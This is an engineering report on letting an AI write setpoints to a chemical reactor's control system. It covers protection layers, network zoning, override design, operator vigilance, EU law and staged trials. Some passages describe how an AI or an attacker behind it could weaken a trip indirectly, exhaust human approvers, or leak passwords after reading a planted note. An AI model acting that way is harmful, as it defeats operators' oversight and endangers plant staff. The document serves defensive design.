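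A cautious plant would treat a bad setpoint from the AI as a control failure, even if the AI runs on a separate server and isn't strictly part of the control system, because its setpoints take effect through the controller. The plant can then claim either the heat condition or the alarm, but not both, for a risk reduction factor of at most ten.

The heat condition still helps. If the AI sends a dangerous setpoint once a year and the condition stops nine in ten of them, the AI adds 0.1 demands a year, for a total of 0.19. The total would be 1.09 without the condition and 0.09 without the AI, so the AI still about doubles the rate.

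The plant can claim the factor of ten only if the check doesn't fail for the same reason as the AI. A feed meter that reads too low gives both a wrong value, so the heat condition provides no protection against that error.

Where a plant claims two layers in one control system, Marszal recommends separate sensors, separate input and output cards, and separate valves, so that the layers share only the processor. He calculates that two such layers can still reduce risk a hundredfold, but that no arrangement with a shared processor can reduce it a thousandfold. A standby controller doesn't count as another layer, because it shares parts with the main controller and takes over only if something detects the main controller's failure.

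### What breaks independence

Engineers usually combine layers in a layer of protection analysis, which multiplies together each layer's probability of failure. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) points out that this method assumes the layers are independent, and extends it to cover cyber attacks. If one fault or attacker defeats two layers together, the multiplication gives the wrong result.

If the reactor's trip and controller shared a thermometer, and its reading stuck at 150 °C, the controller would stop correcting the temperature and the trip would not detect a rise. If the feed then increased, nothing automatic would stop the reactor from overheating. One such failure every 50 years could cause up to 0.02 unprotected events a year, more than 20 times the original rate and worse than the effect of the AI's extra demand.

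Other links are less obvious.

| Link between the AI and the protection | How it can fail | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cooling valve | Frequent setpoint changes wear out the valve that the trip needs to open | The trip also closes a separate feed valve |
| Shared network | The AI's traffic delays or blocks safety signals | Dedicated wiring for safety devices |
| Shared engineering workstation | Anyone who controls it can rewrite both the control logic and the trip logic | A separate workstation, disconnected during normal running |
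| Access to a bypass | The trip is off while the reactor runs | A physical key that the AI can't operate |
| Choice of recipe | In a batch plant, the recipe may also select the trip setting | A person confirms the setting at the SIS |
| Access to alarm limits | The operator gets no warning and the trip has to act more often | No write access to alarm limits |

In the first row, the AI weakens the trip without write access to it. It could also do so through its choice of batch recipe. IEC 61511 allows an SIS to use different settings for different recipes, with the selection made from the operators' screens. An AI that chose the wrong recipe could therefore raise the trip temperature even if the SIS rejected every direct command from it.

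Separate equipment can also fail together. Marszal gives the example of two flow meters with separate connections to the same pipe, where the fluid can clog both at once. Under the 2003 edition, engineers should consider whether material that plugs a relief valve could also plug the SIS sensors. An AI could create such a problem by choosing unusual operating conditions. If it held a reactor at 145 °C for weeks to save energy, and the product left deposits at that temperature, the deposits might foul both thermometers and the relief valve. The hazard study of the AI's setpoint should therefore include its effect on the protective equipment.

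In 2017, investigators found that attackers had used malicious software, later named Triton, against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The attack came to light after the controllers shut down part of the plant. AI played no part in it, and one attack doesn't establish how likely another is, but it shows that separating a safety controller from ordinary control does not guarantee that attackers can't reach it. A relief valve has no program to rewrite, which is a good reason to keep physical protection even where the trip has a high SIL.

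### Confining write access

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment of the SIS. For the network, plants can use IEC 62443, a series of standards on industrial control system security. A plant that follows it groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and controls the connections between zones, called conduits. The plant decides what each conduit may carry and blocks everything else.

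At the reactor, the AI, the control system and the SIS would each have a zone.

| From | To | What may pass |
|---|---|---|
| Control system | AI | Copies of temperatures, feed, valve position and alarms |
| AI | Control system | A temperature setpoint with its timestamp, and the watchdog number |
| SIS | Control system | Readings and trip status |
| Control system | SIS | Only variables that safety engineers have selected, none of which the AI can change |
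| AI | SIS | Nothing, because no conduit exists |

A read-only AI could use one-way transfer and would not need the second row. An AI that writes commands does need it. That also makes the fourth row important, because an attacker who took over a control system computer through the AI's path could try to reach the SIS from there.

The AI also needs its own account. If it used an operator's, the records couldn't show which of them had changed a temperature setting from 150 °C to 153 °C, and cutting off the AI would lock out the operator. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, recommend that code written by an agent run under a dedicated account with few privileges. The logs should record the authenticated caller, the values it sent, the result and any override by an operator. Where possible, passwords should stay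 in the service that needs them, so that an agent misled by a planted note has no password to reveal.

Du and colleagues work at the Advanced Photon Source, a US research facility whose X-ray instruments run on networked controls much like a plant's. They treat an agent as a fallible operator and don't rely on the instructions it is given to keep it within bounds. They propose, among other measures, a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. By default, the gateway lets the agent read a named set of channels and write to none. Staff open individual channels for writing when a task requires it. The gateway can also limit how fast the agent sends commands and log its traffic separately.

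For the reactor, the gateway would leave only the temperature setpoint and the watchdog number open to the agent. The agent couldn't reach the bypasses or alarm limits, even if a developer made a mistake in its software or it wrote its own program to connect to the controls. This is stronger than a check inside the agent's own tools, which such a program could go around. The gateway doesn't check whether 153 °C is a good setpoint, so the control system still has to apply the heat condition.

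One of the facility's existing tools sends an agent's commands through a server that refuses to move equipment while a measurement is running. The server can't stop a second program that writes directly to the controls. The tool also leaves human approval to the agent software, so the equipment moves without review if that software has no approval step. A plant should therefore place its limits at a point that every command to the equipment must pass through. Du and colleagues recommend the gateway for research instruments and report no results from a chemical plant, but the principle doesn't depend on the kind of equipment.

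### AI inside the safety function

An AI might also help protect the plant, for example by recognising a runaway reaction from the pattern of 20 measurements before the temperature reaches 170 °C. Engineers disagree about whether such detection should ever be part of a safety function.

Older standards discourage using AI in the safety layers. For SIL 2, the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 allows a general-purpose controller with a good record only if it does not use AI. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that a similar rule in IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 is based, covers only AI that rearranges a control system after a fault and so makes it unpredictable. On this reading, an AI built in as a normal feature could be acceptable if its behaviour were statistically predictable. Its errors would then count towards the system's allowance for random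 failures.

If a trip that relies on an AI may fail once in 100 demands, and its sensors and valves account for 0.006 of that 0.01, the AI may fail on at most 0.004 of demands, or four in 1,000. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 750 tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real emergencies, and the reactor's ordinary controls should produce a real emergency only about once in 11 years, so nearly all the tests would have to come from a simulator.

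The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a reprint of TR 5469, explains why learned models are poorly suited to this kind of assessment. A model is wrong where its training data omit important cases, and further training on common cases can make it overlook rare but critical ones. If the model keeps learning in service, its behaviour also drifts from what engineers tested.

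TR 5469 sorts AI by technology and by use. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes its three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review class I with existing safety methods, class II only partly, and class III not at all. The six usage levels run from A1, where an AI makes automatic decisions in a safety system, to D, where it has no part in the safety function and no effect on it.

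Flehmig and colleagues designed a level D system for refuelling ships with hydrogen. Their AI estimates the size of a leak and predicts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A conventional emergency shutdown uses separate logic and acts when the gas reaches the lowest concentration that can burn. But both may use the same sensors. A sensor that read too low could then both make the AI underestimate the danger and delay the shutdown, so separate logic alone doesn't make the two fully independent.

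An AI that writes setpoints fits level D less well because, although it takes no part in the trip, it can change how often the trip has to act. A plant that claims level D for such an AI should have to support the claim with an expected demand rate as well as a network diagram.

In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025), Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expects that anyone who used AI in a safety function today would have to defend taking that risk. Later, after an accident that AI could have prevented, a company might have to defend not using it. Some colleagues say that moment will never come, and others think it has already passed for simpler applications. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), railways don't currently use AI for tasks that lives depend on, such as detecting obstacles on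 the track.

TS 22440, a three-part technical specification that will succeed TR 5469, should give engineers firmer rules. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the German standards body, says that Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance, and Part 3 gives examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* project listing shows that the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as under development and found no existing standard on AI in safety-critical systems.

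For now, a plant could reasonably let an AI request an earlier shutdown but never delay or cancel one. The reactor's automatic trip at 170 °C would work as before, so the reactor would be no less protected if the AI missed a problem, provided that nobody had relaxed the trip because of the AI. False alarms from the AI would still cause unnecessary shutdowns.

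## Whether a person can take over in time

A trip protects the reactor by shutting it down, which loses production and requires another start-up. An operator who steps in earlier can often prevent the trip, and companies that let an AI write commands usually promise that a person can take over at any time. But the reactor may heat up too fast for an operator to step in, and months of watching an AI work well can make an operator slower to react.

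### Four forms of oversight

"Human oversight" can mean different jobs. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes between approving each action, supervising with the power to interrupt, and setting only the goals and limits. Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 adds another, in which the AI acts unless a person vetoes the action in time.

| Form of oversight | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing | Main weakness at the reactor |
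|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each command | Accepts or rejects every new setpoint | The setpoint stays as it is | Up to 96 decisions in a shift |
| Vetoing within a time window | Can block a setpoint before the AI writes it | The AI writes it | The window may be too short to judge the setpoint |
| Supervising with power to stop | Watches the reactor and disconnects the AI if necessary | The AI keeps writing | Almost nothing happens for weeks |
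| Setting goals only | States the product quality and limits, then reviews results | The AI keeps writing | Nobody may be following the reactor when something fails |

A veto gives an operator less control than it seems to. If the operator needs five minutes to work out whether 152 °C is safe, a two-minute window lets them veto only setpoints that are obviously wrong. A seven-minute window would be long enough, but this AI writes every five minutes, so the next proposal would arrive before the window closed. Vetoes suit slower decisions, such as a change of feed planned for the afternoon.

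Sharma and Pursiainen expect one system to combine several of these forms. They recommend human supervision for steady running, and human approval for restoring service after a failure, where a mistake could do serious harm. They accept full automation for tasks such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds, if fixed safeguards surround it. They want people to set the goals and limits in a crisis. At a reactor that may trip within minutes, people would have to set them beforehand.

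### Building the override

An override has to work when the AI is frozen, misbehaving or slow to answer. A "stop" button on the AI's own web page fails the first of these tests, because a frozen server can't process the click. For the reactor, a sound design would meet these requirements:

- Operators can reach the override from the screen they normally use. They also have a physical switch, wired directly to the controller, in case the screen freezes. Neither route passes through the AI.
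- It takes effect at once. The control system discards any setpoint still on its way and doesn't wait for the AI to finish its five-minute cycle.
- It leaves the reactor in a known mode, which the screen displays. The temperature controller stays in automatic and moves gradually to the stored setpoint of 150 °C. If the override put the loop in manual instead, the cooling valve would stay where it was, and an operator who didn't know this might think the loop was still correcting the temperature.
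- The AI can't write again until a person turns its enable switch back on.
- Staff test both routes regularly, including while the AI is frozen and while it is in the middle of a write. A software update can break a button that worked when engineers installed it.

Sharma and Pursiainen point to ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international specification on the controllability of AI. It covers whether people can observe an AI system's state and take control from it, and how to verify that they can.

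Agents that carry out plans need a further rule for overrides that come partway through a plan. If an agent has started a standby cooling pump and is about to raise the feed when the operator overrides it, the control system should cancel the feed change but leave the pump running, since stopping it could make matters worse. The operator may then want to control a single valve. Similarly, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) says that a system in which people normally direct whole tasks must fall back after a fault to lower levels of automation, where people can intervene in fine detail.

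An override stops the AI's commands but doesn't remove heat from the tank. If the AI chose a bad setpoint, returning it to 150 °C may be enough. If the cooling has failed, the operator still has to cut the feed.

### A time budget for the reactor

Suppose the reactor loses about half its cooling and the temperature rises by 2 °C a minute. It then takes five minutes to go from the alarm at 160 °C to the trip at 170 °C. The operator's response might take longer than that:

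| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 1 |
| Work out the cause | 5 |
| Act | 1 |
| Wait for the process to respond | 2 |
| Total | 9 |

The reactor would trip four minutes before the operator's action took effect, so the operator can't count as protection against this fault in the safety analysis, however good the override button is.

At 0.5 °C a minute, alarm to trip takes 20 minutes, which leaves 11 to spare. The operator can then be a real layer of protection, though with the usual chance of failing at least one time in a hundred and more typically one in ten. The dividing line is the rate at which the temperature rises 10 °C in nine minutes:

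10 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.1 °C per minute

These sums slightly overstate the time an operator has, because a hotter reactor also produces more heat and so warms faster and faster. Suppose fouling has cut the cooling capacity to 470 kW. At the normal feed, the temperature is rising by 0.5 °C a minute as it passes the alarm, but it reaches the trip after about 13 minutes, instead of the 20 it would take at a constant rate. With half the cooling gone, the estimate falls from five minutes to just over four. The fouled jacket that could remove only 420 kW left about nine minutes, which would use up the whole budget.

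The nine-minute total is also invented, and diagnosis time is its least certain part. A plant should measure diagnosis time in drills and plan for a slow response, because an average doesn't show the worst cases. If one operator in ten needs 12 minutes to find the cause, that operator takes 16 minutes in total, which is too long even for the slower fault.

Operators can gain time by acting before they understand the problem. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) suggested using responses that operators have practised until they are automatic. At the reactor, this might mean stopping the feed first and looking for the cause afterwards. Skipping the five-minute diagnosis cuts the response to four minutes, and operators have just over four when half the cooling is lost. The response is worth training for, but the margin is too small to rely on. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown suitable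 only for processes that can safely wait several minutes for a diagnosis. A process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

Earlier notice would help more. With 470 kW of cooling and a setpoint of 153 °C, the temperature starts to rise slowly about 36 minutes before it reaches the alarm limit. The cooling valve is fully open throughout, so an operator who checked it would have plenty of warning.

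### What watching does to an operator

An operator is unlikely to be watching when a rare fault occurs. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic alarms therefore have to detect rare faults.

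Good control can also hide a fault. As deposits build up in the cooling jacket, the controller opens the valve a little further each week, and the temperature looks normal until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor for unusual movements as well as bad values. An alarm that sounds when the reactor's cooling valve has been more than 90 percent open for ten minutes would partly meet that aim.

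Taking over is hard even when the operator notices the fault in time. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with very few actions, while beginners make it swing around the target. These skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent a year watching an AI may make the process swing as a beginner would. It is then hard to tell whether the fault or the operator's own corrections are causing the swings.

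Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator working within the time budget has five minutes to do the same and find the fault.

Bainbridge saw a contradiction in installing a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asking the operator to check those decisions. The computer may weigh more measurements, faster, than any person can follow, so the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Some operators disliked this arrangement, and at one automated plant they switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

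### How strong the evidence is

*Ironies of Automation* draws on earlier studies and reports no experiment of its own. Later researchers tested parts of its argument. In a 1995 experiment, people used an expert system for a navigation task until the system failed. Those who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do, and those who had kept more control lost less of their understanding.

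A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 such experiments found that more automation generally improved routine performance but made people worse at resuming the task by hand. This harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. An advisory AI that recommends 152 °C is already choosing an action, so keeping an AI read-only may do less to keep operators alert than its supporters hope.

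Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that these results apply to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students. More automation improved routine performance in one of those four, worsened it in another and made no difference in two. Only one of the four measured how well people resumed the task by hand, and it found no effect. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator became more aware of the plant's state as the system automated more of their procedures. But they reported no result for taking over by hand, which matters most for an override.

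A more recent experiment came closer to a chemical control room. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, had 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, run a simulated formaldehyde plant through three upsets. They analysed the results of 87. The participants worked in four groups, each with more support than the last:

- ordinary alarms;
- alarms ranked by importance;
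- ranked alarms and on-screen procedures;
- ranked alarms, on-screen procedures and an AI that detected the fault early and recommended steps.

In two of the upsets, which affected the pressure in a methanol tank, people with the AI reacted and recovered faster than people with only on-screen procedures. In the hardest upset, the reactor was at risk of overheating amid a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep it under control for 18 minutes, until a field worker was expected to have repaired the cooling. The AI group acknowledged more alarms in that upset, but its outcomes were not significantly better.

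Ranking the alarms seemed to help more in that upset. People with ranked alarms failed less often than people with ordinary ones, although they set the cooling less accurately. Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between the two groups, so one or two differences like these could have arisen by chance.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reported that AI support lowered people's perceived workload and made them more aware of the situation. The 47 participants used a simulator of the same process, and the two research teams overlap, so the study does not independently confirm the earlier one. In both experiments the AI only gave advice. Neither tested operators who had to take over after months of letting an AI write commands, so for that case plants still depend largely on Bainbridge's reasoning and their own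 drills.

### Practice and alarm load

Bainbridge's remedy for fading skill was to have operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that was not possible, practise on a simulator. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly recommends that people regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work.

If the plant disconnected the reactor's AI for one eight-hour shift a week, it would lose only about 5 percent of the AI's running time. But with five crews taking turns, each would practise just once every five weeks or so. Nothing would go wrong on most of those shifts, so operators would stay practised at normal running but learn little about faults.

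Operators can practise handling faults on a simulator, but nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so Bainbridge advised teaching general problem-solving strategies. Training operators only to follow procedures is also inadequate, because the plant keeps them partly to handle situations the procedures don't cover. The most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice at work.

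Under the authority table, the AI may write commands only while no alarm is active, so in many upsets the operator will have to take over just as the alarm starts. Bainbridge argued that an operator taking over needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but this operator will have had less practice and will have more to do.

Extra messages from the AI can make this worse. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a constant stream of alerts from decision-support systems can overload operators and delay their response. Instead of separate messages for the lost connection, the changed mode and the new setpoint, the control system could show one line that ends with where the operator should look: "AI off, returning to 150 °C, cooling valve fully open."

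### Approval by habit

Requiring an operator to approve every command does not reliably keep them in control, because people stop reading requests that are nearly always fine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identify this approval fatigue as a core weakness in the oversight of agents. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

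At the reactor, an attacker who controlled the AI could send 50 trivial requests and then a dangerous one with a reassuring explanation. The control system, not the AI, should therefore write the summary of each request, using its own data. A request summarized as "New setpoint 152 °C, needs 520 kW, cooling limit 510 kW" is hard to approve by accident.

Evidence from medicine suggests that a wrong recommendation can strongly influence a person's judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced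 readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. These figures can't be applied directly to a control room, where the work is different and an AI that was wrong so often would soon be removed, but they show that experience only partly protected the radiologists.

One response is to ask for approval less often. Panigrahi (2026), in *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, suggests that an agent should proceed with familiar low-risk actions, pause for a quick confirmation in moderate cases, and wait for a full review where the risk or novelty is high. The people who run the process should set the thresholds, because software suppliers and IT departments don't know the consequences of a missed warning on a particular line. Panigrahi is a co-founder of an industrial software company and reports no trial of the scheme, but a plant can easily adopt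 one of the proposed measurements, the time people spend on each case. Very short times suggest inadequate review, since an operator who approves a higher feed in two seconds has probably not checked the cooling.

A simulator is a better place than a working plant to test operators' attention with deliberately bad requests. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to increase a computer's failures artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that the person who approves an action shouldn't be someone who benefits from it, which would rule out a shift supervisor whose bonus depends on production.

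### When people override protection wrongly

The opposite danger is that a person takes over in time but makes things worse. The best-known case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979. After a fault elsewhere in the plant, a relief valve opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

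The emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor, as they should have. But the operators saw a high water level in one vessel and concluded that the cooling system was getting too full, a danger their training had stressed. Within minutes they cut back the emergency water. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and nothing separated the important ones from the rest. Over two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak by closing a backup valve, and about half the reactor core melted.

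The operators were attentive and used their working controls promptly, but their diagnosis was wrong. The reactor's time budget is based on an operator finding the right cause in five minutes, and at Three Mile Island a trained crew took hours. An override that can stop the AI should therefore not be able to stop the trip.

Designers of the override can also learn from the misleading light. After an override, the screen should show the setpoint the controller is using and the measured position of the valve, not only a message that the control system has sent a command.

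### Who overrules whom

When commands conflict, the safety system usually takes precedence, followed by the operator, then conventional control, and finally the AI. The cases above explain most of this order.

The safety system overrules the operator because it acts within seconds and because an unnecessary trip might lose a day's production, while blocking a necessary one could destroy the reactor. Operators sometimes have good reasons to bypass a trip, such as testing it, but they should arrange the bypass in advance, with a key and a second person's agreement, because the middle of an upset is a bad time to decide that the trip is mistaken.

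Operators overrule conventional control because they can know things that no sensor measures. Someone standing beside a tank, for example, may hear that the stirrer has lost its blades. The operator then needs to be able to switch the loop to manual and cut the feed. This freedom applies to ordinary control loops and shouldn't extend to the interlocks that prevent dangerous combinations of equipment from running.

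Conventional control takes priority over the AI because engineers can test conventional control more fully and because it has to keep the reactor running without the AI. If it rejects a setpoint that breaks the heat condition, the AI can't override the rejection. Some rejected setpoints may have been right, and in those cases the plant loses a little efficiency.

The order matters mainly for commands that could make the plant less safe. An operator may trip the reactor by hand at any time, even if the safety system has detected no problem, and the AI may be allowed to request an early shutdown. No person or system lower in the order can cancel a protective action started by one higher up.

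Abbas and colleagues propose a system that would make this order harder to maintain. It would offer automated help when it detected that operators were overloaded or predicted that they would likely fail, and it could request approval to take over the recovery. The operator would formally remain in charge but would have to judge the request when most overloaded. For a known fault, it would be simpler to have a conventional program cut the feed before the operator reaches that point.

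### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. The overseers must also be able to bring it to a stop in a safe state, using a button or a similar procedure. Sharma and Pursiainen add that oversight can include built-in limits that the system can't override, and that the overseers need suitable competence, training and authority.

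The Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation, and Article 14 doesn't set a response time. A reactor could therefore have a stop button that complies with the Act even though no operator would press it in time to prevent a trip.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties and changed which industrial systems they cover.

| Use of the AI | Does Article 14 apply? | Date |
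|---|---|---|
| Safety component in critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment, where an outside body must assess the product | Yes, unless the Commission finds that the product's own rules protect people at least as well | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of machinery | Not directly; the Machinery Regulation will have corresponding rules | By 2 August 2028 |
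| Any other optimiser in a factory or chemical works | No | – |

The deadline for critical infrastructure had been 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. An ordinary chemical plant isn't on the critical infrastructure list, so the reactor's AI would probably fall under Article 14 only if it counted as a safety component of a regulated product.

Much therefore depends on the definition of "safety component", which the amendment changed. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to the amendment's introduction, AI intended solely to optimise performance has no such purpose. But a component also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property, whatever its purpose, so a supplier can't avoid the rules just by calling its product an optimiser. For example, an AI that adjusts chlorine dosing at a waterworks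 to save money could be a safety component if a bad setpoint could make the water unsafe.

Machinery, such as a robot on a packaging line, now falls under separate rules. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, already requires that people can correct a machine with self-learning control at any time to keep it safe. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act's list of products, which exempts it from the Act's technical obligations, according to the French workplace safety body EUROGIP. The Commission must instead add requirements that reflect those obligations, including human oversight, to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028, about 18 months after the regulation takes effect.

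The high-risk rules also exempt an AI system that was on the market before the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private water company that installs an AI in 2027 could therefore run it for years without a legal duty under Article 14.

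## What a read-only trial must show before the AI may write

An operator may not be able to step in before the reactor trips, so the plant needs good evidence about the AI before giving it write access. Most of that evidence comes from read-only trials, either in advisory mode or in shadow mode, where the AI computes commands from live data and nobody applies them. Both kinds of trial find many errors, but the AI's commands don't fully determine what the plant does next in either one.

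### Eight stages

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide, recommends moving from offline tests and simulation to shadow mode, then to limited live use, and to full use only after engineers have tested the monitoring and the means of switching back. *LC-Opt* (2025), on liquid cooling in data centres, adds a physical test rig before shadow mode and begins live control on a non-critical part of the cooling system. For a process plant, engineers can arrange these steps in eight stages.

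| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Whether the AI's choices look sensible in conditions the plant has met | How the plant would have responded to them |
| Simulator | What happens when the AI's commands take effect, including during faults | Anything missing from the simulator |
| Controller hardware in a test rig | Whether the write interface, watchdog and fallback work on real controllers | How the real process behaves |
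| Shadow mode | Late or missing data, faulty sensors and poor forecasts | The effects of the AI's commands |
| Advisory mode | How the plant responds to the advice that operators accept | The effects of the advice they reject |
| Attended closed loop, narrow limits | Whether the AI can correct its own errors | Behaviour outside the narrow limits |
| Unattended closed loop | Slow wear, seasonal effects and problems at shift changes | Faults that haven't occurred yet |
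| Wider limits | Whether the extra freedom brings any benefit | Faults that haven't occurred yet |

"Unattended" here means that an operator is on shift with the usual duties, but nobody has the specific job of watching the AI.

Replaying recorded data through a controller takes little effort, but the results are easy to misread. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) describes running a controller alongside the record of a real production batch. At each step the controller received the batch's recorded state and gave its advice, but the next state came from the record whatever it had advised. If its advice at 10:00 would have ruined the batch by 10:30, it would still have received the readings of a good batch at 10:30. Any improvement the test shows is therefore a prediction by the controller's own model. The method's advantage is that it uses real data, and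 the researchers chose it partly because they had no independent model of the process to test against.

A simulator does let the AI's errors build up, and engineers can later compare its results with the plant's. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports such a comparison for a learned controller that switched a factory's heating and cooling equipment on and off and chose between two temperature setpoints. The controller was stable both in simulation and in the real factory. When scoring performance, the researchers let a run continue after the fallback took over, because the AI regained control once the temperature was back in range. That is realistic, but a plant that scores a trial this way should count the fallback's interventions separately, because a good average could hide the fact that the fallback had to intervene every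 day.

Engineers should use the test rig to try to make the system fail. They can freeze the reactor's AI, unplug its network cable, restart it halfway through a write and have it request 158 °C. These tests don't need a realistic chemical process, and it is better to run them before a real process depends on the result.

### Why good advice does not prove good control

Operators filter the AI's advice, so a trial judged only by how well the reactor ran would credit the AI with their judgement. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 recommendations, the operators enter 980, and the reactor runs perfectly. In closed loop, the AI would also have written the other 20 unless a limit had stopped them. Those rejected recommendations are the most valuable result of the trial, so operators should record why they rejected each one.

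A read-only AI also doesn't have to deal with the results of its own mistakes. Suppose the AI adjusts the temperature setpoint to remove an impurity, and the effect of each change appears before the next. The AI chooses the change that should bring the error to zero, but the impurity responds *r* times as strongly as its model predicts. Each write then leaves this error:

new error = (1 − r) × old error

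If r is 1.5, an error of 0.4 percentage points becomes −0.2, then 0.1, and keeps shrinking toward zero. If r is 2.5, it becomes −0.6, then 0.9, then −1.35, and the swings keep growing. Limits on the setpoint would cap the swings without removing their cause. In shadow mode, both versions of the AI would recommend a change in the right direction when the impurity was too high, so an engineer reading the log might approve either.

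Engineers can partly close this gap by comparing the AI's forecasts with what happens when operators move the setpoint. If operators seldom move it, engineers can make a few small, deliberate changes, as they do before installing MPC. This comparison would reveal a model that was wrong by a factor of 2.5, but would be less likely to reveal a conflict with another controller that develops over several hours of frequent writes.

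Rare conditions may not occur during a read-only trial. If the reactor's cooling jacket fouls once every two years on average, a six-month trial has only about a 22 percent chance of including it. The trial would have to run for six years to have a 95 percent chance. The plant has to test such faults in a simulator or on a rig, however long the read-only trial lasts.

### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

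The best-documented case of a chemical plant going through most of these stages is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. JSR owned the plant when the project began, and ENEOS Materials has owned it since April 2022. Nearly everything known about the case comes from these owners and from Yokogawa, which supplied the AI. The most recent account, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, appeared in coverage that Yokogawa sponsored.

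Much of the process was already automatic, but operators still adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible to reduce the column's need for fresh steam. Rain or snow could upset the balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. Attempts to automate the valves with conventional control had failed. According to Control Global, ENEOS looked for a task like this and did not want to replace controllers that worked well.

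The project started in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The AI learned by trial and error on a simulator of the plant. Yokogawa (2022) lists the checks that followed. On past data, engineers checked whether the control was stable and how the AI responded to problems. On live data, they checked whether the product met its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the AI's instructions. If they couldn't explain the AI's behaviour, or the energy saving was unclear, they retrained it.

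Operators then spent six months reviewing the AI's recommended valve settings and entering the ones they accepted. This was a stronger test than most advisory trials because the operators were used to adjusting the valves every 15 minutes. They could apply the advice at roughly the pace the process needed, and the AI had to work with the results. At the invented reactor, the AI computes a setpoint every five minutes, so manual entry would be much less like closed-loop control.

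The AI had direct control for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. ENEOS reports no manual takeover and no off-specification product in that time. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, fixed rules limited what the AI could do, and operators could return to conventional operation at any time.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The team had the right to stop it, but some operators evidently didn't feel free to do so without asking. Before starting a closed-loop trial, a plant should tell every shift that nobody needs permission to disconnect the AI.

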